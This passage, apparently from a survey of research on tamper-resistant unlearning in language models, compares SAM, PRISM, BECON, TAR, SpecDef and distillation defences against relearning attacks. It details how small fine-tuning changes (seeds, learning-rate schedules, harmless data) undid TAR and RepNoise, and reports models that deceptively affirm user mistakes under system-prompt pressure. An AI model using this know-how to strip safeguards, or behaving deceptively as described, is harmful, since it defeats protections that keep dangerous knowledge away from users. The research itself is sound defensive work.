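The evaluation makes the results look firmer than they are. The biology test set has only about 29 questions, so MCU's 3.3-point gain amounts to roughly one question. The description of the attack includes no learning rate or mention of a sweep over rates, although the earlier experiments showed how much the rate matters. In the full results, replacing MCU with SAM gave a better result on cybersecurity (28.5%) but worse results on biology and Years. The figures for MLP breaking with SAM are also identical on cybersecurity and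 Years, which suggests a copying error.

The scoring may also hide some recovery. Like Sondej and Yang, the paper reports the average probability of the right answer instead of how often the model ranks it first. A model that gave every right answer 31% and each wrong one 23% would score 31% here and 100% under the usual WMDP scoring. A score near 25% on this measure is therefore weaker evidence that a model has lost the knowledge than the same score on the usual one, though nothing suggests that the attacked models were as extreme as this example.

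All the evidence for MCU given here comes from the paper that proposed it.

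## Making the unlearned weights stable under small changes

A short relearning attack changes a model's weights only slightly, so it would fail if the model lacked the knowledge both at its released weights and at all nearby weights. Several methods try to produce such a model by adding a stability requirement to an existing unlearning loss, such as NPO's or RMU's.

### The objective and the two-pass update

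Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) began as a way to help models generalize to new data. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied it to unlearning. Let L_f(θ) be the unlearning loss, which is low when the model with weights θ has unlearned the topic, and let L_r(θ) be the ordinary loss on the retain set. SAM solves

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_f(θ + δ) ] + λ × L_r(θ)

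Here δ is a change to the weights, ‖δ‖ is its length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and ρ is the largest length allowed. The inner maximum represents an attacker looking for the nearby weights where unlearning fails most. The outer minimum makes that worst failure as small as possible.

Finding the exact worst change would take a separate search at every step. SAM instead treats the loss near θ as a straight slope, so that the worst change points directly uphill. With g as the gradient of L_f at θ,

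δ = ρ × g / ‖g‖

One update works as follows:

1. The training program computes g on a batch of forget text.
2. It temporarily shifts the weights by δ.
3. It computes the gradient of L_f again, on the same batch, at the shifted weights.
4. It computes the gradient of L_r on a batch of retain text at the unshifted weights.
5. It undoes the shift and updates θ with the gradient from step 3 plus λ times the gradient from step 4.

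SAM's extra pass makes each training step slower. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) measured 7.7 seconds per step for NPO with a retain term and 11.1 seconds for NPO with SAM.

### The link to curvature

Putting δ back into the unlearning loss gives, for small ρ,

L_f(θ + δ) ≈ L_f(θ) + ρ‖g‖

SAM therefore penalizes a steep loss. It also penalizes curvature, because the gradient at the shifted weights is approximately

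g + ρ × H g / ‖g‖

where the Hessian H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The second pass picks up the curvature in the uphill direction without computing H, which would be far too large to store.

Low curvature helps because the same change in the weights raises the unlearning loss by less. Suppose the loss for a single weight w is ½cw² and unlearning has brought w to 0. If the curvature c is 100, moving w by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. If c is 1, the same move raises it by only 0.005, and the attacker has to move w by 1 to raise the loss by 0.5.

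The derivation assumes that the attacker minimizes the exact negative of the unlearning loss. This assumption holds for gradient ascent but not for NPO, whose gradient fades as the answer to be forgotten becomes improbable. The NPO loss can therefore be flat where the ordinary loss, which a real attacker minimizes, is still steep. Fan and colleagues plotted the ordinary loss around their models, and it looked much smoother with SAM. However, the plots follow two random directions through the weights, whereas an attacker follows the gradient.

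### What SAM adds to NPO, GradDiff and RMU

Fan and colleagues unlearned biology from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned it on a few randomly chosen examples from the forget set. They averaged the results over five such draws. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, converted from the paper's figures, which are one minus accuracy. Before unlearning, the model scores about 64% on WMDP-Bio and 58% on MMLU.

| Method | MMLU | Before attack | 20 examples, 1 epoch | 40 examples, 1 epoch | 60 examples, 1 epoch | 20 examples, 3 epochs |
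|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO + SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| GradDiff | 43% | 27% | 55% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| GradDiff + SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 55% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU + SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% | 59% |

SAM slows recovery in every case, but it helps RMU much less than the other two methods. With NPO, its advantage is 22 points after three epochs on 20 examples and 8 points after one epoch on 60 examples. Both attacks train on 60 examples in total, counting repeats, so SAM seems to protect better against repetition than against new text. After training on the 60 different examples, the model unlearned using NPO with SAM has regained about three quarters of the original model's lead over guessing.

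The NPO and GradDiff models had also lost 12 to 16 points on MMLU before any attack. SAM did not cause most of that loss, so the loss doesn't explain the gap between the versions with and without SAM. But it may slow relearning, and the experiment has no filtered model for comparison.

Four other ways of smoothing the loss also helped NPO:

- randomized smoothing, which averages the unlearning loss over random shifts of the weights
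- a gradient penalty, which adds ρ‖g‖ to the loss directly
- curvature regularization, which penalizes how much the gradient changes after a small shift
- weight averaging, which averages versions of the model saved during unlearning

After the attack with 60 examples, these models scored between 57% and 60%. SAM was the best of the five, but the small differences suggest that smoothing in general matters more than the particular technique.

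SAM made less difference on MUSE, the benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books. On the books, relearning raised NPO's score for word-for-word recall from 0 to 67.5. With SAM, the score after relearning was 58.4, and the original model scored 99.6. On the news articles, the scores after relearning were 56.6 without SAM and 51.5 with it. The original model scored 58.3, so both unlearned models had recovered most of the recall they had lost.

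The radius ρ needs tuning. In the tests on the books, a ρ of 0.001 was no better than plain NPO at preventing word-for-word recall. A ρ of 0.1 reduced recall after the attack to 53.0, but it also lowered the score for retained knowledge to 23.9, compared with 35.5 at a ρ of 0.01. Fan and colleagues chose 0.01.

### Smoothing the activations as well

PRISM, by Yan and colleagues, extends SAM. It trains a probe on one layer's activations to separate forget text from harmless text, even under small disturbances to those activations. During unlearning, an extra loss pushes the activations on forget text into the region the probe classifies as harmless. PRISM applies SAM to this loss and the NPO loss together.

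It also removes the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient. With g_f and g_r as the two gradients,

new g_f = g_f − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

The remaining update is at right angles to g_r, so a sufficiently small step along it leaves the retain loss almost unchanged.

The table shows results on the Harry Potter books during a relearning attack. Each cell gives scores for word-for-word recall of the books, answering questions about them, and retained knowledge, in that order. The original model scored 99.7, 45.9 and 69.4.

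| Method | Before attack | 50 steps | 75 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0 / 0 / 31.3 | 3.2 / 0.3 / 32.6 | 10.7 / 16.5 / 52.9 | 20.6 / 34.1 / 61.3 |
| NPO + SAM | 0 / 0 / 32.8 | 3.5 / 0 / 8.7 | 8.2 / 13.3 / 29.0 | 15.6 / 35.4 / 60.7 |
| PRISM | 0 / 0 / 49.6 | 0.7 / 0.3 / 46.6 | 5.4 / 16.8 / 61.6 | 6.8 / 33.0 / 63.2 |

At step 50, NPO with SAM had lost almost all its retained knowledge, which Yan and colleagues call a catastrophic collapse. The collapse was temporary, and the retained-knowledge score reached 60.7 by step 100. SAM may not have caused it. When the attacker had only 100 examples, the score fell to 6.0 for NPO with a retain term and no SAM, compared with 18.4 for NPO with SAM. NPO with SAM scored zero on questions at step 50, but this is weak evidence of resistance because the model had almost lost its retained knowledge too.

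A test that ended at step 50 would have shown no recovery on the questions for any of the three methods. By step 100, all three had recovered about three quarters of the original score, and the scores were still rising. PRISM's clear advantage is in word-for-word recall. Removing SAM from PRISM raised that recall from 6.8 to 16.7 at step 100 but left the question score about the same, at 32.3. Smoothing seems to have limited relearning of the books' exact wording much more than relearning of their content.

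On the news articles, PRISM gave little protection of either kind. After 100 steps, its recall score was 56.0, compared with 58.3 for the original model, and its question score was 52.9, compared with 63.9.

### Plateaus and uneven curvature

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) starts from the attacker's loss. Earlier work tried to slow fine-tuning by making the curvature of this loss very uneven, as measured by the condition number κ, the largest curvature divided by the smallest. If κ is 100, plain gradient descent must take small steps to stay stable in the most curved direction. At the standard step size, it removes only 1% of the remaining distance per step in the flattest direction.

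Nguyen and colleagues point out that a high κ doesn't guarantee slow learning. The usual formula gives an upper limit on the remaining distance, and the attacker may do much better than the limit, particularly if the loss is steep at the released weights. Their method, BECON, therefore adds two kinds of term to the unlearning loss. The plateau term takes a small trial step in the attacker's direction and penalizes the resulting drop in the attacker's loss:

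plateau loss = L_attack(θ) − L_attack(θ − ρ × g / ‖g‖) ≈ ρ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the attacker's loss. The full version gives more weight to the examples whose loss changes most. The other terms raise κ. For these, the method splits a batch into small groups, computes each group's gradient, and makes the largest gradient larger and the smallest one smaller. This is a substitute for changing the extremes of curvature directly, which would take more compute. The unlearning test used a model with 7 billion weights and split a batch of four examples into two groups, so the method used only two gradients in place of the curvature.

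The plateau term resembles SAM's penalty, but raising the largest curvature works against what SAM does. In a separate test on safety training, the plateau term alone reduced the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning from 23.9% to 10.4%, while the curvature terms alone reduced it only to 20.1%. Using both reduced it to 3.7%.

Nguyen and colleagues compared unlearning using NPO with and without BECON on Zephyr-7B, averaging over three seeds. Both models scored 26% on WMDP-Bio before relearning. After three epochs of relearning, plain NPO had risen to 51%, while NPO with BECON was still at 26%. With 60 relearning examples, plain NPO scored 63% and NPO with BECON scored 36%.

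These are the largest gains from any method of this kind, but they come from a very light attack. It used a single learning rate of 1e-5 and updated the weights after every four examples, so one pass through 60 examples takes 15 steps. The main unlearning results also include only the forget score, which can't show whether BECON slowed all learning. A comparison with Fan and colleagues' figure of 55% for NPO with SAM after 60 examples is only suggestive, because the two teams used different unlearning settings.

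The theory behind BECON covers plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss. Attackers usually use AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. On a plateau, where every gradient is small, plain gradient descent takes very small steps, but AdamW keeps taking steps of nearly full size and can get across much sooner.

### Fine-tuning that nobody intended as an attack

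*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) addresses customers accidentally undoing unlearning when they fine-tune a model on harmless data. Its method, invariance-based unlearning (ILU), is based on invariant risk minimization, which is a way to find a solution that works in several training environments at once. In ILU, the environments are fine-tuning tasks, and a penalty added to the unlearning loss favours weights that stay unlearned after fine-tuning on those tasks.

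The developer cannot know every task a model will later be fine-tuned on, but using one fine-tuning dataset unrelated to the forget topic in ILU was enough to protect against fine-tuning on others. Across six fine-tuning tasks, ILU improved average robustness on WMDP by 23% over RMU, and the models still learned the new tasks as well as before. These results apply to fine-tuning by ordinary customers and don't show whether ILU resists attackers who have text on the forgotten topic.

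Fan and colleagues tried a similar test with 60 examples from news articles, school mathematics problems or film reviews. NPO with SAM kept lower WMDP-Bio scores than plain NPO on all three, although SAM's training had used none of these datasets.

### Attackers who move further

The SAM objective covers weight changes of length ρ or less and places no limit on the loss beyond that distance. Increasing ρ cannot solve this, because the protected region must always be smaller than the distance that unlearning moved the weights. Otherwise it would include the original weights, where the model has all its old knowledge. SAM doesn't guarantee safety within the radius either, since it checks only one point for each batch.

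The radii in use are also tiny. AdamW's first step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate. At a rate of 1e-5, a full fine-tuning step on 7 billion weights therefore has a length of about

0.00001 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.84

This is more than 80 times the ρ of 0.01 that Fan and colleagues chose. A single step of an ordinary attack can take the model far outside the region that SAM checks. SAM's measured benefits must come from flatness that happens to extend beyond that region, and the only way to measure how far is to attack the model.

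Lee and colleagues significantly weakened SAM's resistance with a 500-step attack, which suggests that the resistance doesn't extend very far. The attacks on WMDP in this section use at most tens of examples and three epochs, which anyone with the weights and a rented graphics card could easily exceed.

Nguyen and colleagues show most clearly how protection fades, though they studied safety training rather than unlearning. They fine-tuned protected versions of Llama-2-7B on harmful instructions and measured the share of answers that were harmful, using RepNoise and tamper-resistant meta-learning (TAR) as comparisons. Each result comes from one seed.

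| Method | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

BECON is far ahead after five epochs, behind RepNoise after 20, and almost level with both after 100. The learning rate matters just as much. In five-epoch attacks, BECON's share of harmful answers rose from 1.0% at a rate of 1e-5 to 34.3% at 5e-5 and 47.9% at 1e-4. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. Their relearning attack on WMDP used 1e-5, the rate at which BECON did best in this sweep. The best rate for an attacker may differ between the two tasks, so the WMDP attack needs to be tested at other learning rates before anyone relies on the 36% figure.

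## Training against simulated attackers

SAM prepares a model for one small shift of its weights, but a real attacker takes hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each dependent on the one before. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) comes closer to a real attack by simulating whole fine-tuning attacks during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that TAR withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps, whereas earlier safeguards broke down after a handful. TAR became the best-known defence of its kind, but outside testers soon broke it.

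### The algorithm

TAR adapts the structure of meta-learning to find starting weights from which an attacker makes little progress. Researchers usually use meta-learning to find weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly.

Before that search, the developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, which doesn't have to resist fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues used one they call Random Mapping, which gives each token in the vocabulary its own random vectors and pushes the activations in every layer toward them. RMU, by contrast, pushes one layer's activations toward a single random vector.

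The main phase then repeats the following update 750 times:

1. The training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. At several points along the way, it computes a resistance loss on forget text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
3. It computes the gradient of that loss at each of these points and averages the gradients.
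4. It computes the gradient of a retain loss on the model itself, which has not been through the attack.
5. It discards the copy and updates the model with a weighted sum of the two gradients.

Together, these updates (the outer loop) minimize

L_TAR = λ × mean over attacks of L_resist(attack(θ)) + L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues set λ to 4 for biology and cybersecurity and to 3 for chemistry. The retain loss adds the ordinary loss on retain text to the squared distance between the model's current activations on that text and its activations before this phase.

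The resistance loss is the negative of the entropy, which measures how evenly the attacked copy spreads its predictions over the vocabulary:

entropy = −Σ p(w) × log p(w)

Entropy is highest when the copy assigns every token the same probability. With Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is about 11.8. TAR therefore trains the model so that, even after an attack, it cannot predict the next word in a text on the forget topic.

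An older approach maximized the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried it, the model learned to make that loss spike in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but it fell again later. With the entropy version, the loss eventually stayed high through all 64 steps.

The gradient in step 3 is an approximation. If the attacker uses plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the exact gradient with respect to the starting weights is

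(I − ηH₁)(I − ηH₂) … (I − ηH₆₄) × gradient at the attacked weights

Each H is the Hessian (the matrix of curvatures) of the attacker's loss at one step, and I is the identity matrix. The product accounts for how a different starting point would have changed the attacker's path. Computing it for a model with billions of weights would take far too much memory and time, so TAR replaces the whole product with I. This means it applies the gradient at the attacked weights directly to the starting weights.

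Even with this shortcut, 750 updates require 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions with 8, 16, 32 and 64 inner steps and attacked each for 1,000 steps. Versions trained with more inner steps resisted the attack longer, keeping the attacker's loss high for more steps.

They also tested each phase separately. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 70.5% before unlearning.

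| Version | Before attacks | After attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Random Mapping only | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both (TAR) | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Nearly all the resistance comes from the simulated attacks. Without Random Mapping, the model scored lower on biology after the attacks than before them, so fine-tuning on the topic was damaging the model rather than improving its knowledge. Similarly, when the full version of TAR kept the forget score low after an attack, the attacked model also did badly on general knowledge.

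### What TAR withstood in the original tests

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, repeating each attack with three seeds. The attacks varied in data, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and type of fine-tuning, and ran for 500 steps by default. The table gives WMDP scores before the attacks and the average score after them.

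| Topic | Original model | RMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2 → 64.9% | 28.1 → 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5 → 46.0% | 28.4 → 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5 → 42.2% | 23.6 → 28.6% |

TAR did much better on these figures, although it lowered the model's general accuracy by about 11 points. But an attacker needs only one attack to work, and the average score can stay low even when several do. If five of the 26 biology attacks had raised the score to 65% and the other 21 had left it at 28%, the average would still be 35%.

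Some attacks succeeded. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's resistance varied against LoRA and against some learning rates that its training had not covered. In training, all six simulated biology attackers had used full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 2e-5 or 4e-5.

An attack that combined harmless text with forget text had broken an earlier version of TAR. The biology score after this attack was 58.7% when TAR's training left the attack out and 29.7% when the training included it. Including it also lowered the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but developers cannot patch a model that people have already downloaded. The result also suggests that TAR works best against attacks its developer has thought of.

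Ordinary fine-tuning still worked, at least at a low learning rate. Two passes over economics texts at a learning rate of 2e-6 raised the model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But customers would have to keep the forget topic out of their data, because training on it could damage the whole model.

### How small changes undid TAR and RepNoise

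The figures above come from a revised version of the TAR paper. The first version claimed resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. RepNoise makes activations on harmful text resemble noise. Its paper similarly claimed that the model still refused more than 90% of the harmful questions in a test after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful questions and answers.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested both claims on the published models. It used only fine-tuning, which both defences were supposed to resist, and mostly kept to the original attack settings. Any one of several small changes was enough to undo the protection.

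Changing the random seed can make attacks on RepNoise and TAR much more effective. RepNoise's original test code presented the training examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR with five seeds each. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. In the new tests, each attack raised the score above 60% in at least one run. The originally reported scores fell within the range of the new runs, so the first tests were accurate but happened to use seeds that favoured the defence.

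Replacing the custom training code with a widely used library made the attacks on both defences succeed more consistently. For TAR, Qi and colleagues also found that the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. They suspected that this instability was damaging the model before it could relearn anything. A gentler learning-rate schedule removed most of the spike, and the attack then recovered most of the biology score in every run. TAR's entropy loss was meant to keep the attacker's loss high throughout the attack, but against these attacks TAR seems to have depended on the initial spike, much like the older approach it replaced.

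Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to restore much of the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on its own retain set restored most of its biology score. Qi and colleagues argue that this text could not have retaught the forgotten knowledge, so the knowledge must have been there all along. The argument is weaker for TAR than it looks, because the retain set consists of biology-related passages that a language model had not labelled as cell biology. Some of these passages may have taught the model things that WMDP-Bio tests, and only the same attack on a filtered model could show how much.

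The first published TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio under the usual scoring of the letters A to D. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers pick out the answer from its reply. The score rose above 45% without any fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues also object to averaging over attacks. In the first TAR paper, 20 of the 28 biology attacks were variations on fine-tuning with one dataset, so the mean was a poor measure of resistance to a determined attacker. They recommend narrower claims, like safe ratings. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common tools.

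### The reply

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted several of these findings and traced two of them to mistakes. They blame the high score in the chat format on the harmless instruction data in TAR's retain set, which contained a good deal of material on the forget topic. After they cleaned the data and retrained the model, Qi and colleagues confirmed that this weakness was gone, but the new model had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

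The other mistake was that a software library had been overriding the chosen seeds with a default, so the attacks in the original tests presented their data in orders already used in TAR's training. With the seeds corrected, results after 1,000 steps varied from run to run. Tamirisa and colleagues still saw consistent resistance to nearly all their attacks over the first 500 steps, and they limited the claims in the revised paper accordingly.

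The revision doesn't settle the matter, because its 26 attacks do not include the gentler schedule that Qi and colleagues found reliable, and its main results are still averages. The comparison by Rosati and colleagues also counts against the narrower claim. In it, a TAR model relearned biology in about 66 steps at a learning rate of 3e-5, which lies between the two rates used in TAR's training.

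### Results from a systematic search

Hossain and colleagues included TAR in TamperBench's automated search for the strongest attack settings. The benchmark covers refusals, so its results apply to this style of defence, not to the removal of knowledge. Harmfulness scores again run from 0 to 1.

The published TAR model did better than most. Its worst score over nine attacks was about 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the same Llama model without a defence. However, the TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against about 45% for the undefended model, so part of the difference may come from poorer answers rather than firmer refusals.

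Hossain and colleagues then ran their own tests of TAR and six other defences on three models, using the settings in the original papers. TAR lowered the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. With four of the other defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD), harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, ruined the Llama models' general ability, yet harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70.

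TAR did help against the weak attack that Booster had also resisted, in which most of the data was harmless. A version of TAR tuned against that attack reduced harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22 but, like Booster, failed against the full-strength attack. Training against simulated attacks may therefore be useful against accidental damage, where little of the customer's data is harmful.

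### The same idea applied to a behaviour

A more recent experiment shows how closely the protection can depend on the attack simulated in training. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) tests the unlearning of a behaviour rather than a body of knowledge. The models could answer a question correctly but would affirm a user's mistake when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) told them to please the user. The basic unlearning method trains the model to answer the same way with or without this pressure.

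This removed nearly all the deception, but ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers brought it back. Tang and Khanna explain this with a first-order calculation. If L is the loss on honest answers and g is the gradient the attacker follows, one attack step with learning rate η changes L by approximately

−η × (∇L · g)

Training on honest and deceptive answers to the same question moves the weights in opposite directions, so the dot product of the two gradients is negative and every attack step raises the honesty loss.

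Their attack-aware term adapts TAR to this task. At each update, the training program simulates 16 attack steps at the same learning rate as the attack they later test. It then measures the loss on honest answers at the attacked weights, with and without the pressure, and uses TAR's approximation to apply the gradient to the starting weights. Each update takes ten times as much compute as in the basic method.

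The table shows the share of answers that an automatic check flagged as deceptive, for two reasoning models with 32 billion weights each. Each result comes from one training seed.

| Stage | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.1% | 63.1% |
| Basic method, before attack | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| Basic method, after 10 attack steps | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| With attack-aware term, after 10 attack steps | 4.0% | 10.7% |
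| With attack-aware term, attack at three times the simulated rate | 72.9% | 49.5% |

The term works very well against the attack it was built for, even when the attacker trains on questions that weren't used in the unlearning. But on QwQ it failed after 25 steps, not far beyond the 16 simulated steps, and tripling the learning rate undid most of the protection on both models. In the original tests, TAR's resistance lasted much longer than its simulated attacks, so protection doesn't always fail soon after the simulated number of steps. Both methods were still sensitive to the learning rate.

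The hardened models also focused less on their instructions and the user. Under pressure, QwQ's written reasoning mentioned the user in 34% of cases after the basic method, but in only 7% with the attack-aware term. Tang and Khanna suggest combining the term with a training target that preserves this focus, but leave that to later work.

### Slowing the attacker's optimization

TAR trains a model to resist particular attacks, in the hope that the resistance carries over to others. Domenic Rosati and colleagues instead ask what determines how many steps any fine-tuning attack needs, and whether a developer can control that number. Rosati also led the work on RepNoise.

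A developer could try to make relearning harder in three ways. The first is to place the model at a point where the attacker's loss is high but every small change to the weights makes it higher. Such points are rare in large networks, finding one is computationally intractable, and random noise in training can move the model away from it. The second is to move the weights further from any solution the attacker wants, but a pretrained model usually starts close to one. The remaining option is to change the curvature of the loss.

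Let L be an upper limit on the curvature, d the distance from the released weights to a solution, and ε the precision the attacker wants. Two standard results give a number of steps that is always enough:

plain gradient descent: (L × d)² / ε²

Nesterov's accelerated method: √(2L × d² / ε) − 1

ε is the target gradient size in the first formula and the remaining gap to the lowest loss in the second. Making L 100 times larger multiplies the value of the first formula by 10,000 and that of the second by about ten. As with the condition number, the most curved direction limits the learning rate, here to about 1/L. If L is large enough, the updates become too small to have any numerical effect.

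The next step links curvature to the weights. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature is at least

σ(A) × σ₁(B) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

Here B is one of the model's weight matrices, and σ₁(B) is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. A and C represent the rest of the network's contribution, and the two cosines measure how well the directions of A, B and C line up. If a developer increases σ₁(B), this minimum rises, unless one of the cosines is close to zero.

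Their method, SpecDef (spectral deformation), raises the curvature without changing what the model outputs. For example, multiplying a number by 1 and then by 1 gives the same result as multiplying it by 0.01 and then by 100. In the second version, a small change to the first factor has 100 times as much effect on the result, and the curvature of a squared error with respect to that factor is 10,000 times as large. SpecDef makes this kind of change in some of the model's layers. It needs no training and takes less than 15 seconds for a model with 20 billion weights.

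The guarantee holds only if the attacker's loss is smooth, and the formula for Nesterov's method also requires the loss to be bowl-shaped near the released weights. Both formulas apply to the loss that is hardest to minimize at a given curvature, so a particular attack may finish much sooner. Nguyen and colleagues raised the same objection to methods based on the condition number. Rosati and colleagues argue that optimizers that estimate the curvature are still slowed, because their estimates are too rough. They exclude attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch or to distill the released one into a new network.

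SpecDef raises the curvature of the loss, whereas SAM looks for weights where curvature is low. Rosati and colleagues doubt that flattening the loss can work in general, since a flatter loss lets the attacker use a higher learning rate. SAM helps against an attacker who moves the weights only a short way, and SpecDef helps against one who has to take tiny steps. TAR's gradients explode early, which looks more like the SpecDef case. That would explain why a gentler start helped the attacker so much, but nobody has shown that the mechanism is the same.

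The paper's other main theorem covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing convergence, including SpecDef. It shows that an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast learning by enlarging the model, and that the resources needed grow only linearly with the model's size. In the example above, an attacker who knows that the factors are 0.01 and 100 can set them back to 1. This requires no relearning, because the model had the same abilities all along.

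Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend slowing convergence only where nobody is trying to defeat it, such as when a customer might undo a safeguard by accident. They conclude that stopping a skilled attacker will take a defence that doesn't rely on controlling the speed of convergence.

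## Distilling the unlearned model into a new student

SAM, TAR and SpecDef keep the original network and are designed to make its weights hard to fine-tune. In Unlearn-and-Distill, Lee and colleagues instead copy the abilities worth keeping into a new network that never held the unwanted knowledge.

### The procedure

1. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method to the original model, which becomes the teacher. The method has to suppress the knowledge in the teacher's outputs, but it doesn't have to resist fine-tuning.
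2. The developer creates a student of the same design with random weights.
3. The training program runs the pretraining text through both networks and updates the student until its next-token probabilities match the teacher's.

The text in step 3 needs no labels and can include the forget topic, because the student learns from the teacher's predictions instead of the words that come next in the text.

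The loss is the same KL divergence as in the oracle-matching experiment, with p(w) as the teacher's probability for token w and q(w) as the student's. This version is known as forward KL because it weights each token by the teacher's probability, so the student pays a heavy penalty for ruling out a token that the teacher considers likely. The gradient with respect to the student's score for token w is

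q(w) − p(w)

This formula depends on the teacher only through p(w), so knowledge in the teacher's weights can reach the student only if it changes the teacher's predictions on the text.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and gives the right answer to a multiplication problem a probability of 90%. After thorough unlearning, it gives each token 25%. If it then serves as the teacher for a new student that also gives each token 25%, the gradient is zero, so the student learns nothing about multiplication from the problem. If less thorough unlearning leaves the teacher giving the right answer 40% and the others 20% each, the student learns to rank the right answer first.

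The random starting weights are essential, because the student that started from the original weights in the oracle-matching experiment kept its head start. Other methods distil without random starting weights, so their results don't address the same question. *DUET* (2026), for example, trains a model to reproduce the refusals that a prompt prefix produces. The distilled model withstands prompts telling it to ignore its instructions, but that is a much weaker test than relearning.

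### Good and poor teachers

Lee and colleagues tried GradDiff, RMU and maximum entropy as the unlearning method in the first step. Maximum entropy trains the model on forget text to give every token the same probability, while ordinary training on the retain set preserves its other abilities. The tests used the same small models, forget topics and 500-step attack as the Korean and arithmetic versions of the oracle-matching experiment.

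With all three methods, the student relearned much more slowly than its teacher did. In some cases, it was nearly as slow as the filtered model.

The least impressive student came from the RMU teacher in arithmetic. The original model answered 88% of addition and subtraction problems correctly and 87% of multiplication and division problems, the skill to be forgotten. The maximum entropy teacher scored 80% and 1.3%, while the RMU teacher scored 62% and 6.8%. The RMU teacher's student therefore had a worse model of addition to copy and more traces of multiplication to learn from. Other learning rates didn't give RMU a better compromise. With a lower rate it scored 76% on addition and subtraction but 23% on multiplication and division, and with a higher rate it scored 44% and 2.5%.

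RMU was also the weakest method on Korean. Maximum entropy raised the Korean loss from 3.5 to 12.4, about the loss of a model that gives all 256,000 tokens in the Gemma 2 vocabulary the same probability. The English loss rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Even at its lowest learning rate, RMU raised the English loss to 5.46 and the Korean loss to only 7.3. A developer can measure both losses before starting distillation.

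But good scores on the forget set may not be enough to make the student resist relearning. In a preliminary experiment on simple children's stories, the same team made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and then distilled it into a smaller student, which was still vulnerable to relearning. Stories with and without trees are much harder to separate than Korean and English, so the teacher's predictions on harmless text may have revealed what it had apparently forgotten.

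A related effect is another reason for caution. Earlier work found that a teacher with a preference for a certain animal could pass it to a student through text that never mentioned the animal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that this transfer doesn't require teacher and student to share starting weights, as it had seemed to, or even an architecture or pretraining corpus. The effect concerns preferences that a teacher has, not knowledge that someone has suppressed, but it means that random starting weights alone don't guarantee a clean student.

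### Damaging the weights in part

Training a student from random weights takes about as long as pretraining. Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO) is a cheaper variant that starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ_student = (1 − α) × θ_teacher + α × β × N

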